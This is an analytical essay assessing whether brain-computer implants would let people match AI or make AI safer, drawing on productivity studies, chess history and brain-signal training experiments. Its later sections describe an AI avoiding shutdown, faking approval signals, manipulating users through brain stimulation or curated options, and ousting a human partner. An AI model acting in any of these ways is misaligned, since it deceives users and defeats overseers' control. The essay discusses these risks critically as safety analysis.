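Competition can push people into a choice that leaves all of them worse off. Suppose two equally good lawyers want one promotion, worth 10 points to whoever gets it. Without implants, each has an even chance, worth 5 points on average. An implant guarantees victory over a rival without one, but its price and surgical risk together take away 4 points. If only one lawyer gets an implant, she ends up with 6 points instead of 5, and her rival gets 0. So he gets one too. Each then has an even chance again, but after subtracting 4 points for the implant, each averages 1 point instead of 5. Neither would do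 better by refusing alone, because that would leave them with 0.

The example assumes that the implant affects only who wins. If it also made both lawyers better at their work, their clients would benefit and the lawyers might earn more in total. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg made this point about cognitive enhancement in 2009. Height helps someone stand out only if others are shorter, but the ability to solve a hard medical problem is useful even if many other people have it. Implants have so far given healthy people neither kind of benefit, and how much pressure would be harmful depends on which kind they provide.

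Another worry is that implants could widen inequality. Insurers pay to restore lost abilities but would probably not pay for enhancement, so the first healthy users would be rich. If the implant raised their earnings, they could afford the next model, and their lead would grow. The usual reply is that new technology starts out expensive and then spreads. Within a few decades, mobile phones went from a luxury for executives to something most adults in the world own.

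Brain implants are less likely than phones to become cheap and widespread. Mass production lowers the price of chips, but an operation also needs a theatre, an anaesthetist and follow-up care. Cochlear implants have been available for some 40 years and insurers often cover them, yet by most estimates no more than about a tenth of the American adults who could benefit have one. Neuralink plans to automate surgery to reduce this cost, and prices could fall a long way if it succeeds. Access would still lag in countries with few neurosurgeons, because one has to be on hand in case an operation goes wrong.

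## Would a faster link make a person with an AI as capable as the AI?

The fourth premise of the bandwidth argument is that a person with a fast enough link to an AI would be about as capable as the AI. A link can speed up communication, but capability also depends on how well the person reasons. For example, someone who receives a long proof in a millisecond may still need a week to understand it.

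Anyone with an AI can trivially match its results by accepting whatever it produces. The claim that a person with an AI can be as capable as the AI is therefore worth testing only if the person contributes something to the result.

### Human and machine output on the same measure

Musk compares the choices a person makes with the raw capacity of a cable, and his figures imply a ten-billion-fold gap. It would be fairer to measure a language model's output the way Zheng and Meister measure a typist's. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, of about 4 characters each. At 1 bit per character, it produces 400 bits per second, which is 40 times the rate of a fast typist and about 30 times that of a person in conversation.

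The figure of 400 applies to a human reader. A second copy of the model could predict the text much better. If the model always picks its most probable token, a copy with the same prompt could write the whole answer itself, so receiving the answer would give the copy no information.

A company can also run 1,000 copies of a model at once, which would produce 400,000 bits per second if they all worked on different things. Even one copy produces 4,800 words a minute, about 21 times as fast as an ordinary person reads. Sending the text straight into the brain wouldn't obviously help, since people's eyes already take in far more information than people use.

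These rates measure speed, not ability. A small model that gets most mathematics problems wrong may write faster than a large one that gets them right. Similarly, raising a person's output to 400 bits per second wouldn't make them better at mathematics.

### What removing the delay would gain

The benefit of faster communication depends on how much of a person's working time goes on communicating. Call that share f, and suppose that a new link makes communication k times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The work as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

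1 / (1 − f + f/k)

If communication becomes instant, f/k falls to zero and the factor is 1/(1 − f), the most that any link could achieve. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

| Share of time spent communicating | Speed-up if communication is 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
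| 20% | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

People in conversation convey about three times as many bits per second as the average typist, so dictating instead of typing would make communication roughly three times as fast. If communicating by typing takes a fifth of someone's time, switching to dictation would make them 15 per cent faster overall. Replacing dictation with a perfect implant that made communication instantaneous would add only another 8 per cent.

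A faster link could make a person 40 times as fast, enough to match the model in the illustration, only if they now spent 97.5 per cent of their time communicating. They would have a minute and a half of each hour left for thinking. The formula also overstates the gain, because it assumes that nobody thinks while they type. Some people with paralysis do spend most of their working time getting words out, so a faster implant can help them far more than it would help other people.

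### How people working with AI divide their time

The most detailed records of people working with AI come from programmers. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), 21 programmers used Copilot, an early AI tool that suggests code as a person types. They then watched recordings of their screens and labelled what they had been doing. Checking suggestions took 22.4 per cent of their time, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14 per cent and waiting for suggestions 4 per cent. If writing new code had consisted entirely of typing, an instant link would have made them 1.16 times as fast.

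*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 16 developers working on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4 per cent waiting for it. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

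That trial tested tools from early 2025. METR, which ran it, later found signs of a speed-up with newer tools (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took part again, and their tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR considers the new data unreliable, partly because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true speed-up could be larger. Some developers also worked on something else while the AI was busy, which made task times hard to measure.

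Some newer AI tools, called agents, carry out many steps of a task on their own. They save people a lot of writing but leave them with work to supervise. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82 per cent of participants said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks for which participants didn't, on average, report saving time. Developers in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) watched the agent work in real time for 84 per cent of their prompts, even though they could have done something else. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) suggests that understanding what an agent has done probably takes more effort than writing the next prompt.

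Poor output seems to lose people more time than giving instructions does. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), users of coding agents described what had lost them time. Of 67 answers, 49 per cent mentioned wrong or low-quality output, 21 per cent mentioned prompting and steering, and 18 per cent mentioned checking. These percentages are shares of answers and don't measure how many hours each problem took.

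*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) lists the main activities in supervising an agent as planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching and fixing things by hand. A faster link would mainly speed up the parts of planning and teaching that involve entering words into the computer. None of these studies separates entering words from working out what to say, so none gives a value for f. A value between 0.1 and 0.3 seems plausible for programmers, which would limit them to between 1.1 and 1.4 times their present speed.

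### Bostrom's objections

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that implants were unlikely to make people superintelligent, partly because of the medical risks. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. An implant could thus harm the abilities that a healthy person hoped it would improve.

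He also argued that people could get most of the benefits more safely by using their eyes and hands with a computer outside the body. In the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?*, a researcher makes the same point about Cerebro, the machine in the X-Men comics that helps a telepath find other mutants. He says he would rather tell a computer what he was looking for and let it search. This objection is stronger now than it was in 2014, because computers accept instructions in ordinary language. It is weaker for things that people can't easily put into words, such as a remembered face.

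Bostrom's deepest objection is that extra data would do little to speed up thinking unless the brain could also interpret it faster. Upgrading every part of the brain involved in that interpretation would mean replacing almost the whole brain with an artificial one. Anyone who could build such a thing would already have a human-level AI and would have no need to implant it.

Bostrom says that processing is the limit, but he concludes too quickly that nearly all of it would need upgrading. A few narrow limits, such as working memory, might account for much of the difficulty. According to AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, people can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at once, whereas digital minds could have much larger working memories. A doctor considering twelve interacting symptoms can think about only a few at a time and may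 miss how they fit together. An implant that let her hold all twelve in mind would improve her reasoning and leave most of her brain as it was. But nobody knows how to build one, and delivering the symptoms faster wouldn't have the same effect, since she can already glance at a list.

### People and AI working together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, done without implants, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by about 0.23.

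In one task that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. When participants had to identify birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people alone scored 81 per cent and the two together scored 90 per cent. Across all the experiments, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

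This is strong evidence against premise 4. Saying whether a review is real or fake takes one bit, and participants could already see the AI's answer and send their own, so a faster link couldn't have recovered the four percentage points that the combination lost. Participants needed a better way to tell when the AI was right.

Those experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a similar pattern across 420 papers on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, this time by 0.53. Far fewer comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the combinations scored 0.35 below whichever partner did better alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each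 stage, so some errors probably remain.

Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This could be a coincidence, because the experiments differed in many other ways, but it makes sense. Someone who decides what a report should argue and leaves the AI to check its arithmetic doesn't have to be better than the AI at arithmetic.

Both reviews cover mostly short experiments. People who worked with one AI for years might learn when to trust it, and an implant might eventually help them do so. But this would get harder as the AI improved, because they would be unable to recognise a growing share of its remaining mistakes.

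### What happened to chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that were overtaking them. In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

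Seven years later, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. They used three ordinary computers, controlled by keyboard and mouse, and beat teams that included grandmasters. Choosing a move takes only about 5 bits, since a typical position offers about 35 legal moves. Kasparov credited their win to their skill at getting the computers to look deeply into the right positions.

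People contributed less to this success as chess programs improved. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use any program they like. Nearly all games at the highest level are now draws. That leaves people very little room to improve on the program, though it doesn't prove that they add nothing, because perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw anyway. Most of the games would presumably still be draws if the players had an instant link to their computers.

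Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. In other work, people usually have to decide what they want an AI to do, so they may remain useful for longer than in chess. But they would be useful because they know what they want, which doesn't make them as capable as the AI.

### Short instructions for long tasks

AI systems can now do a lot of work from a short request. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A system with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are mostly software problems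 with clear criteria for success, so real projects may need more guidance.

Suppose a developer uses 300 words to give an agent a task that would take the developer 16 hours. The request is about 1,500 characters, or 1,500 bits, and takes the average typist six minutes. An instant link would save those six minutes, which is less than 1 per cent of the 16 hours the developer avoids by delegating. Those minutes are a larger share of the time the developer still spends. If checking the result takes half an hour, the total is 36 minutes, and removing the typing would make the developer 1.2 times as fast.

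In practice, developers may be unable to properly check the code that AI agents write. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with it. Of those who reported what made review hard, 51 per cent had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. A faster link would bring them the code sooner, but they would still have to understand it.

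A few words aren't always enough. The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and knew things that nobody had written down. One described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual case involving old data. The AI didn't know about the case, and the developer said such knowledge was very hard to pass on.

This is a better argument for a high-bandwidth link than slow typing is, because five years of experience could contain far more than 1,500 bits. But a decoder can read only what is active in the brain, and a developer isn't thinking about all of that experience at once. The developer might not think of the unusual case until the AI was about to delete the line. If the AI asked then, the developer could answer in one word.

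### Signals that people never put into words

A link might also carry information that people don't normally express. In *Brain-Computer Interface Technologies in the Coming Decades*, Lance, Kerick and colleagues (2012) argue that brain activity contains far more information than behaviour reveals, including signals associated with noticing an error, preferring one product to another, getting tired or having too much to think about. They expected the limited bandwidth between people and machines to become a more serious constraint as computers improved.

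Thorsten Zander and colleagues demonstrated one version of this in 2016. Participants watched a cursor jump around a grid while electrodes on the scalp recorded their reactions. A computer learned to distinguish reactions to jumps towards a target from reactions to jumps away from it, and made the cursor more likely to jump in the directions the reactions favoured. The cursor reached the target in fewer moves than it would have at random, although the participants didn't know they were influencing it.

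Such reactions carry few bits. If a decoder judges with 80 per cent accuracy whether a person approves or disapproves of something, and both are equally likely, each judgement conveys 0.28 bits. Two judgements a second would add about half a bit per second, far less than talking. But the reactions arrive within a second and take no effort. A person reading a draft could react to every sentence, but would comment aloud on only a few.

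Earlier experiments used brain responses to search images. In 2006 Adam Gerson, Lucas Parra and Paul Sajda showed five people ten pictures a second, too fast for them to press a button for each one. A decoder used the participants' brain responses to sort 2,500 pictures, and moved 92 per cent of the ones they were looking for into the first 250. At the time, people were much better than computers at recognising objects, so the combination could beat the computer alone. Computer vision has since improved so much that a person has much less to add to this kind of search, as happened in chess.

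Better electrodes couldn't pick up an error signal for a mistake the person hasn't noticed, because the brain doesn't produce one. The developers who struggle to find faults in plausible-looking code would send no useful signal about the faults they miss.

Preferences are more promising, because people know best what they like, however capable the AI becomes. A decoder could help an AI write music for someone or judge when an explanation had confused them. Whether it could also teach an AI human values is a question about safety. Lance and colleagues caution that most of the research behind these ideas averaged results over many people or many trials. The same methods generally fail when a computer has to interpret one person's brain activity at a single moment in everyday life. Signals that are easier to collect, such as where someone looks or which sentences they delete, may provide much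 of the same information.

### Faster tools and different thinking

Amdahl's formula assumes that people do the same work, only faster. Douglas Engelbart, who helped invent the computer mouse, gave a reason to doubt this in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He tied a pencil to a brick and found it slow and clumsy to write with. He argued that if people had never had a better pencil, they would have written less and organised their ideas differently. In his view, people think with a system of languages, tools, methods and training, and changing one part can change the others.

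He imagined a writer with a machine that could rearrange old drafts in moments. The writer could try more versions and add new ideas as they came up, and so might produce a better document, not just the same one sooner. Word processors have since made this way of writing routine.

Small delays change how people work. In 2014 Zhicheng Liu and Jeffrey Heer added half a second to each operation in a program for exploring data. People did less with the program and examined less of the data. A link that removed the effort of asking an AI a question might similarly lead someone to ask 30 questions instead of five, and the formula would not include the benefit of those extra questions.

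Easier communication can also make people think less carefully. In 1998 Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne gave people a sliding-tile puzzle and made entering each move more laborious for some of them. Those people planned further ahead and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. Similarly, Musk expects that faster communication would make people more verbose.

Engelbart's argument is the best reason to think that a faster link could improve reasoning and not just communication. But it supports better tools of every kind, so it doesn't show that an implant would beat a good screen and microphone. An AI agent may also take minutes or hours to finish a task, so much of the delay people face comes from the AI's work. The argument also doesn't imply that the person would become as capable as the AI. Writers with word processors can produce better books, but how much better depends on what they can recognise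 as an improvement.

### Linking brains or adding processing

Besides connecting a person to a computer, an implant could in principle join several brains or add connections within one. These proposals are speculative, because no implant has been shown to raise general intelligence in a healthy person.

Researchers at the University of Washington linked groups of three people in 2019. Two of them watched a game similar to Tetris and decided whether the falling piece needed rotating. The third couldn't see where the piece had to fit. A computer read each decision from scalp recordings and sent it to the third person through magnetic stimulation of the brain, which produced a flash of light. The five groups averaged 81 per cent accuracy. Each decision was a yes or a no, which the participants could have conveyed faster and more reliably by speaking.

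Bostrom thought people couldn't download ideas directly from one another because brains have no common format, according to *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of his chapter. He took organisations more seriously as a route to greater intelligence. Groups can become more capable by communicating better, giving their members better incentives and removing bureaucracy. A committee whose members distrust one another wouldn't necessarily make better decisions if they could exchange messages a thousand times as fast.

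Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about ways of making people more intelligent, considers artificial connections between parts of the brain in *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022). More connections might let distant regions work together in new ways, but he also gives reasons why they might not help. The brain may already make all the connections it can use, and adults may have spare ones. Or people may need to discover better ways of thinking, which their existing brains could carry out. He notes one objection to this last suggestion, which is that differences in intelligence are partly inherited, and genes presumably affect intelligence through the structure of the brain.

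If structure does matter, it could in principle be improved, but this doesn't show that adding wires would improve it. Genes affect how a brain grows over many years, whereas an implant would have to fit into one that has already developed. Benson-Tilsen's broader survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), covers brain interfaces alongside genetic and other methods. He is more optimistic about changing the genes of future children than about implants, though those children would take decades to grow up.

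Even a successful enhancement would have to keep up with improvements in AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, favours making people more intelligent but argues that this can't keep pace with unrestrained AI development. It compares the attempt to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T. Such a horse is possible in principle, but engineers would learn to build fast cars long before they could build it. The analogy is persuasive about which would come first, because AI developers can test a new design in weeks or months, while surgeons would need years to learn whether an implant was safe. If governments or companies slowed AI down, enhancement would have more time to catch up, but it would still need a method that works.

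## Would merging with AI make it safer?

The fifth premise of the bandwidth argument is that a fast link between brains and AI would keep AI safe and people in charge. People who accept it give four reasons, and often run them together:

- A richer channel would tell an AI more exactly what people want.
- People could supervise AI systems that are now too fast for them.
- The AI would become a layer of the person, leaving no separate party to fear.
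- People with implants would be intelligent enough to solve alignment themselves.

Each reason depends on different assumptions, and some require different devices. A device only has to record brain activity to tell an AI what someone wants, but it would also have to stimulate the brain for the AI to feel like part of the person's own mind.

### Telling an AI what people want

Musk told CCTV in September 2026 that anything that speeds up communication would improve alignment. He also admitted that today's implants fall far short of the link he imagines, according to *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026). Faster communication would make AI safer only if AI systems go wrong because they lack information about what people want. The brain would also have to contain that information, decoders would have to extract it, and the AI would have to act on it.

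Companies align language models partly by asking people to rate answers and training the models to produce highly rated ones. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) argues that ratings capture only part of how people value things. For example, one person may like an answer because it is kind and another because it is short, yet both give it the same rating. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, proposes training AI on brain recordings as well, which might reveal the difference. A recording might also show how funny, dull or disgusting someone found each sentence, and few people could report all of that as they read. The idea is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment.

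### Training AI with brain signals

Researchers have tried simpler versions, mostly with simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning. The program controlling the robot tries actions, receives a number called a reward for some of them, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the program may never reach it by chance. Engineers can add rewards for progress, but they must design them by hand for each task.

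Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used brain signals instead of hand-designed rewards to train a simulated robot arm. When people notice a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response. Kim's decoder estimated the probability of that response, and the reward was 1 minus that probability. The arm had to move a can without hitting four obstacles. Late in training, it succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts, compared with 54 per cent for an arm trained with hand-designed rewards. An arm that received only a reward for finishing and penalties for collisions never succeeded.

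The recordings came from 12 people in an earlier experiment who had watched a real robot, not Kim's arm, so the software must have used some rule to choose when to replay a response to a mistake. The result shows that a robot can learn from a noisy signal, since the decoder was right only about 70 to 90 per cent of the time for most people. But the arm can't have learned how much space these people would have wanted it to leave around the obstacles, which is the sort of preference Kim hopes robots will learn.

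Giving brain signals more weight in a robot's training doesn't always help. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a robot succeeded 22 per cent of the time without brain signals and 37 per cent when they had a moderate weight in the reward. With the heaviest weight, success fell to 14 per cent. Kim, however, found that the heaviest weight worked best. Results varied so much between runs that neither experiment establishes the best weight.

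In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity from 21 people with a device that shines near-infrared light through the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen. Some watched a robot pick up and place a cube, some steered it, and some did both. A decoder used their brain activity to judge whether each of the robot's actions was good. Adding these judgements to a simulated robot's reward made almost no difference, but using them to adjust its estimates of how much future reward an action would bring helped it learn faster. This gain shrank when the researchers corrupted the decoder's output, so the brain signals probably contributed.

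Two details limit what this means for safety. The signals stopped helping once the robot already succeeded in more than about a fifth of its attempts, whereas Musk worries about AI that is far more capable than people. The researchers also trained the decoder with labels from programs that already did the task nearly perfectly. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not match what the participants thought. No program could supply the right answers for a question such as how to divide a city's budget.

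In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues came closer to measuring preferences. Ten people each judged 130 AI-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. A decoder identified their answers with about 81 per cent accuracy from scalp recordings made just before the button press. When the decoder detects dissatisfaction, the system rewrites the prompt and makes another image. Participants reported being more satisfied on average, but the image model doesn't learn from their responses. With satisfied and unsatisfied answers equally common, the decoder supplies about 0.3 bits per image, compared with one bit from the button.

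Accuracy on such a balanced test is also a poor guide to how well a decoder would help an AI find a rare good plan. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans, of which 10 are good, and a decoder judges a person's reactions with 80 per cent accuracy. It accepts 8 of the good plans and 198 of the bad ones, so only about 4 per cent of the accepted plans are good. Repeating the measurement would remove random errors, but it would not correct cases where the person wrongly likes a bad plan.

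### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

Even a perfect decoder would not determine what the AI does with the information. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether connecting AI to brains could help it understand human values (*Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*). The questioner thought alignment was hard because AI would struggle to understand those values, but a reply disputed that explanation. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim's hopes well, and reading the victim's reactions would only make the fraud more convincing.

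The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar point about machines in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. A machine may correctly predict that its plan will cause problems for people and carry it out anyway, he writes, because those problems aren't part of its objective. Giving such a machine more data about people's preferences wouldn't fix this.

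An AI rewarded for producing signs of approval in the brain might learn to produce those signs without earning actual approval. Russell gives the example of social media algorithms that were supposed to show people what they would click on, but learned to change people's preferences to get more clicks. A brain recording contains more information than a click, but an AI could still learn to manipulate it in a similar way. The recording may also show a smoker's craving more clearly than the smoker's plan to quit.

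In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes building machines whose objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Brain data could help such a machine, but it could also make the machine confident too early. A machine that is uncertain about these preferences has an incentive to let people correct it, and that incentive weakens as it becomes more certain. Better communication could therefore improve an AI that already pursues what people want, but it can't by itself give an AI that aim.

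niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong that collects arguments on both sides, also doubts that the brain contains a clear list of ultimate goals, separate from habits and plans, for an AI to read. If it doesn't, a faster channel would deliver people's contradictory wishes more quickly, and someone would still have to decide how to reconcile them.

### Supervising faster systems

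A faster link would help people supervise AI if they already understood what it was doing and were slow only in responding, as is sometimes the case. In 2018 Joseph DelPreto and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had seven untrained people watch a robot choose where to drill. A computer monitored their brain signals for signs that they had noticed a mistake, which they then corrected with hand gestures. According to the university, the robot's success rate rose from 70 per cent to more than 97 per cent. Part of that improvement came from the gestures, and the observers could see at a glance which target was right.

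Few decisions by an advanced AI are that easy to check. Developers already struggle to review the code that AI agents write, and users can't report a mistake through a brain link if they haven't noticed it.

Attention is also limited. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour, although each one was easy to see. Someone supervising a reliable AI has a similar job, because nearly everything they see is fine.

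Suppose 100 AI agents each need one decision a minute, and their supervisor takes ten seconds to think about each decision and five to type it. The supervisor can handle four decisions a minute. A direct brain link that eliminated the typing time would raise that to six, leaving 94 agents unchecked. Software that picked out the six riskiest decisions would help much more.

niplav argues that faster interaction gives people only a constant advantage. If an implant makes supervisors twice as fast, the advantage disappears when AI becomes twice as fast too. At that rate of growth every year, even a tenfold improvement would last only about three years and four months. An extra three years could still be valuable if people used them to find a better method.

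niplav also suggests that a person linked to an AI might be able to follow its reasoning as it happens and notice an undesirable step. But someone would first have to translate the AI's internal calculations into ideas a person can grasp. Researchers who work on interpretability are trying to do this, and if they succeed, a screen could show the results. niplav suspects that money for BCIs would do more good if it went to interpretability.

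Supervisors also need the power to intervene. Russell argues that a very intelligent machine with a fixed objective would take steps to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't achieve the objective once it was off. Sending the shutdown command faster wouldn't help if the machine had already prevented the command from working.

### The AI as a layer of the person

Musk's most ambitious reason for merging is that a person and an AI could become one mind. In Tim Urban's account of this view, an AI customised for the person would join the emotional limbic system and the reasoning cortex as a third layer. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and Musk expects them to think of the AI as part of themselves in the same way. If the AI solved a problem, the user would think they had solved it themselves, and if it disagreed with a plan, the disagreement would feel like an inner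 debate.

Musk told Urban that how fully people merge with AI depends on the bandwidth of the link. He thinks an AI connected by a slow link would remain separate and be more likely to turn on people, whereas one with a fast enough link would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. Urban found this hard to believe. He writes in Wait But Why that one night he suddenly understood how the AI could be him, then lost the idea the next day when he tried to explain it to a friend.

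Merging with AI would make it safe only if the AI took its goals from the person and kept doing so as it became more capable. It would not be enough for the AI to feel like part of the person.

The relationship between emotion and reasoning in the brain is a poor guide to whether merging with AI would make it safer. Many neuroscientists reject the idea that evolution simply added a reasoning layer on top of an emotional one, as Joseph Cesario and colleagues explain in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020). The two systems also develop together and depend on the same body, so neither can survive on its own, whereas an AI in a data centre could keep running after its user died.

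Even if the layers were real, they wouldn't be very reassuring. The cortex often overrules older drives, for example when a hungry person sticks to a diet. Most dieters welcome this because they identify with the plan rather than the hunger. In Musk's analogy, the AI takes the place of the planner and the cortex that of the hunger, so the AI might overrule a person's considered wishes for a goal it rated more highly.

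### Who would steer?

Brain stimulation experiments show that people can mistake an outside influence for their own thought. In 1998 Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported that stimulating a small area of a 16-year-old patient's brain with electric current made her laugh. She attributed each laugh to whatever was in front of her, such as a picture or the doctors standing around. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex of patients who were awake during brain surgery. Some felt an urge to move, and with stronger current they believed they had moved when they hadn't.

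The sense of unity that Musk describes therefore wouldn't show that the person was in control. It could even remove a safeguard, because people have less reason to ask where an idea came from and whether to trust it when it feels like their own than when they hear it from a chatbot.

niplav argues that an AI able to send signals into the brain would find it easier to take control of its user. People have had long practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but the brain didn't evolve to resist manipulation of its neurons. Urban raises a similar fear about hackers, who might change how someone votes without the person ever knowing. Nobody has shown that stimulation can install a chosen belief, and today's visual implants struggle to convey a letter of the alphabet. But the danger grows with the benefit, because a link good enough to make an AI part of someone's reasoning would also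 be good enough to distort it.

Software can already control when a device stimulates the brain. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes systems that read brain activity and adjust the electrical current in response, to treat disorders that medicines don't control. Doctors choose the aim of this stimulation. If a general AI controlled both the stimulation and its aim, the user might have no independent way to notice that the aim had changed.

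If the AI could only read the brain, as Altman prefers, it couldn't manipulate its user by stimulating it. The AI could still influence its user through a screen or a voice, and reading their reactions might make it better at this. A read-only link would also give up most of Musk's idea, since the AI would still have to show or tell its user what it had found.

An AI could steer its user's decisions without touching any neurons, by selecting which options the user sees. Picking one plan out of a million takes about 20 bits. If the AI narrows the million down to eight and the person chooses among those, the AI supplies 17 bits and the person supplies 3. Those 3 bits can be enough to keep the person in control if they know what matters and can reject all eight, but they give the person little control if the AI has left out every plan it was steering the person away from.

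In a 2015 survey quoted in replies to niplav's post, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy suggest that the outcome depends on how engineers extend the brain. An artificial extension that worked like the brain and grew into it gradually might preserve the person's values, but connecting the brain to very different software could produce what they call "cyborg values". They also cite Hugo de Garis, who expects the electronic part to become so powerful that the biological part hardly matters.

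### Merging with an AI that isn't safe

Most participants in the forum debate think that merging with AI assumes the alignment problem is already solved. niplav argues that an AI whose goals differed from the person's would have reason to remove them from the partnership, because they could interfere with its plans. In a reply, researcher Carl Shulman calls creating aligned AI through a BCI "quite dubious", because it requires an aligned AI to link with. Such an AI could later supply the implant if people still wanted one.

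This objection is convincing for an AI that already has fixed goals, but weaker for one that develops alongside its user. Parents can influence a child who doesn't yet have good values, and an AI could perhaps similarly learn a person's goals through years of shared activity, as Musk seems to hope. But training would still have to make it adopt those goals rather than just predict them, and nobody has explained how a faster link would do that. niplav couldn't find a clear public account of what merging would involve, and is worried that a company has been built on the idea.

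Merged systems would also have to compete with AI that had no human part. If waiting for a person slowed a merged system down, companies could gain an advantage by using AI alone. Even if merged systems were safe, that wouldn't protect anyone from AI working without a person.

Musk's answer to this concerns power rather than unity. He told Urban that he wanted "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" to decide about the future together. If many people had equally capable AI, no single person or company could dominate, just as one Superman would be less dangerous on a planet full of them. This is a good argument against a monopoly if people can defend themselves as easily as they can attack. It fails for weapons that one person could use to kill millions. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, a billion users would include about a thousand people who did.

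The argument also assumes that each person controls their own AI. If a few companies supplied the same models to all users, those companies would still control the software even if everyone had an implant, and a hidden fault in one model could affect hundreds of millions of people at once.

### Could enhanced people solve alignment?

Some people also hope that implants would make humans intelligent enough to work out how to align AI. This wouldn't require merging with an AI, but the implants would have to improve the kind of thinking alignment needs and arrive in time for people to use them.

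According to Berg (2023), in *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach*, the software consultancy AE Studio initially planned to act on this hope by putting its consulting profits into BCIs that would greatly increase what people could do. niplav suggests that an implant might, for example, let someone look up facts during a conversation or hold 11 items in mind instead of 7. Better working memory could be useful in a field where one argument may depend on many others. But no implant has yet been shown to raise general intelligence in a healthy person.

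If AI develops quickly, brain implants may arrive too late to make it safer. Neuralink's president expects a healthy person to get an implant by about 2029, while Musk's safety conditions suggest the mid-2030s for ordinary customers. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in May 2026. These forecasts come from people who build AI, and their dates may slip as Neuralink's have. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, which still leaves too little time to test an implant in thousands of patients over several years.

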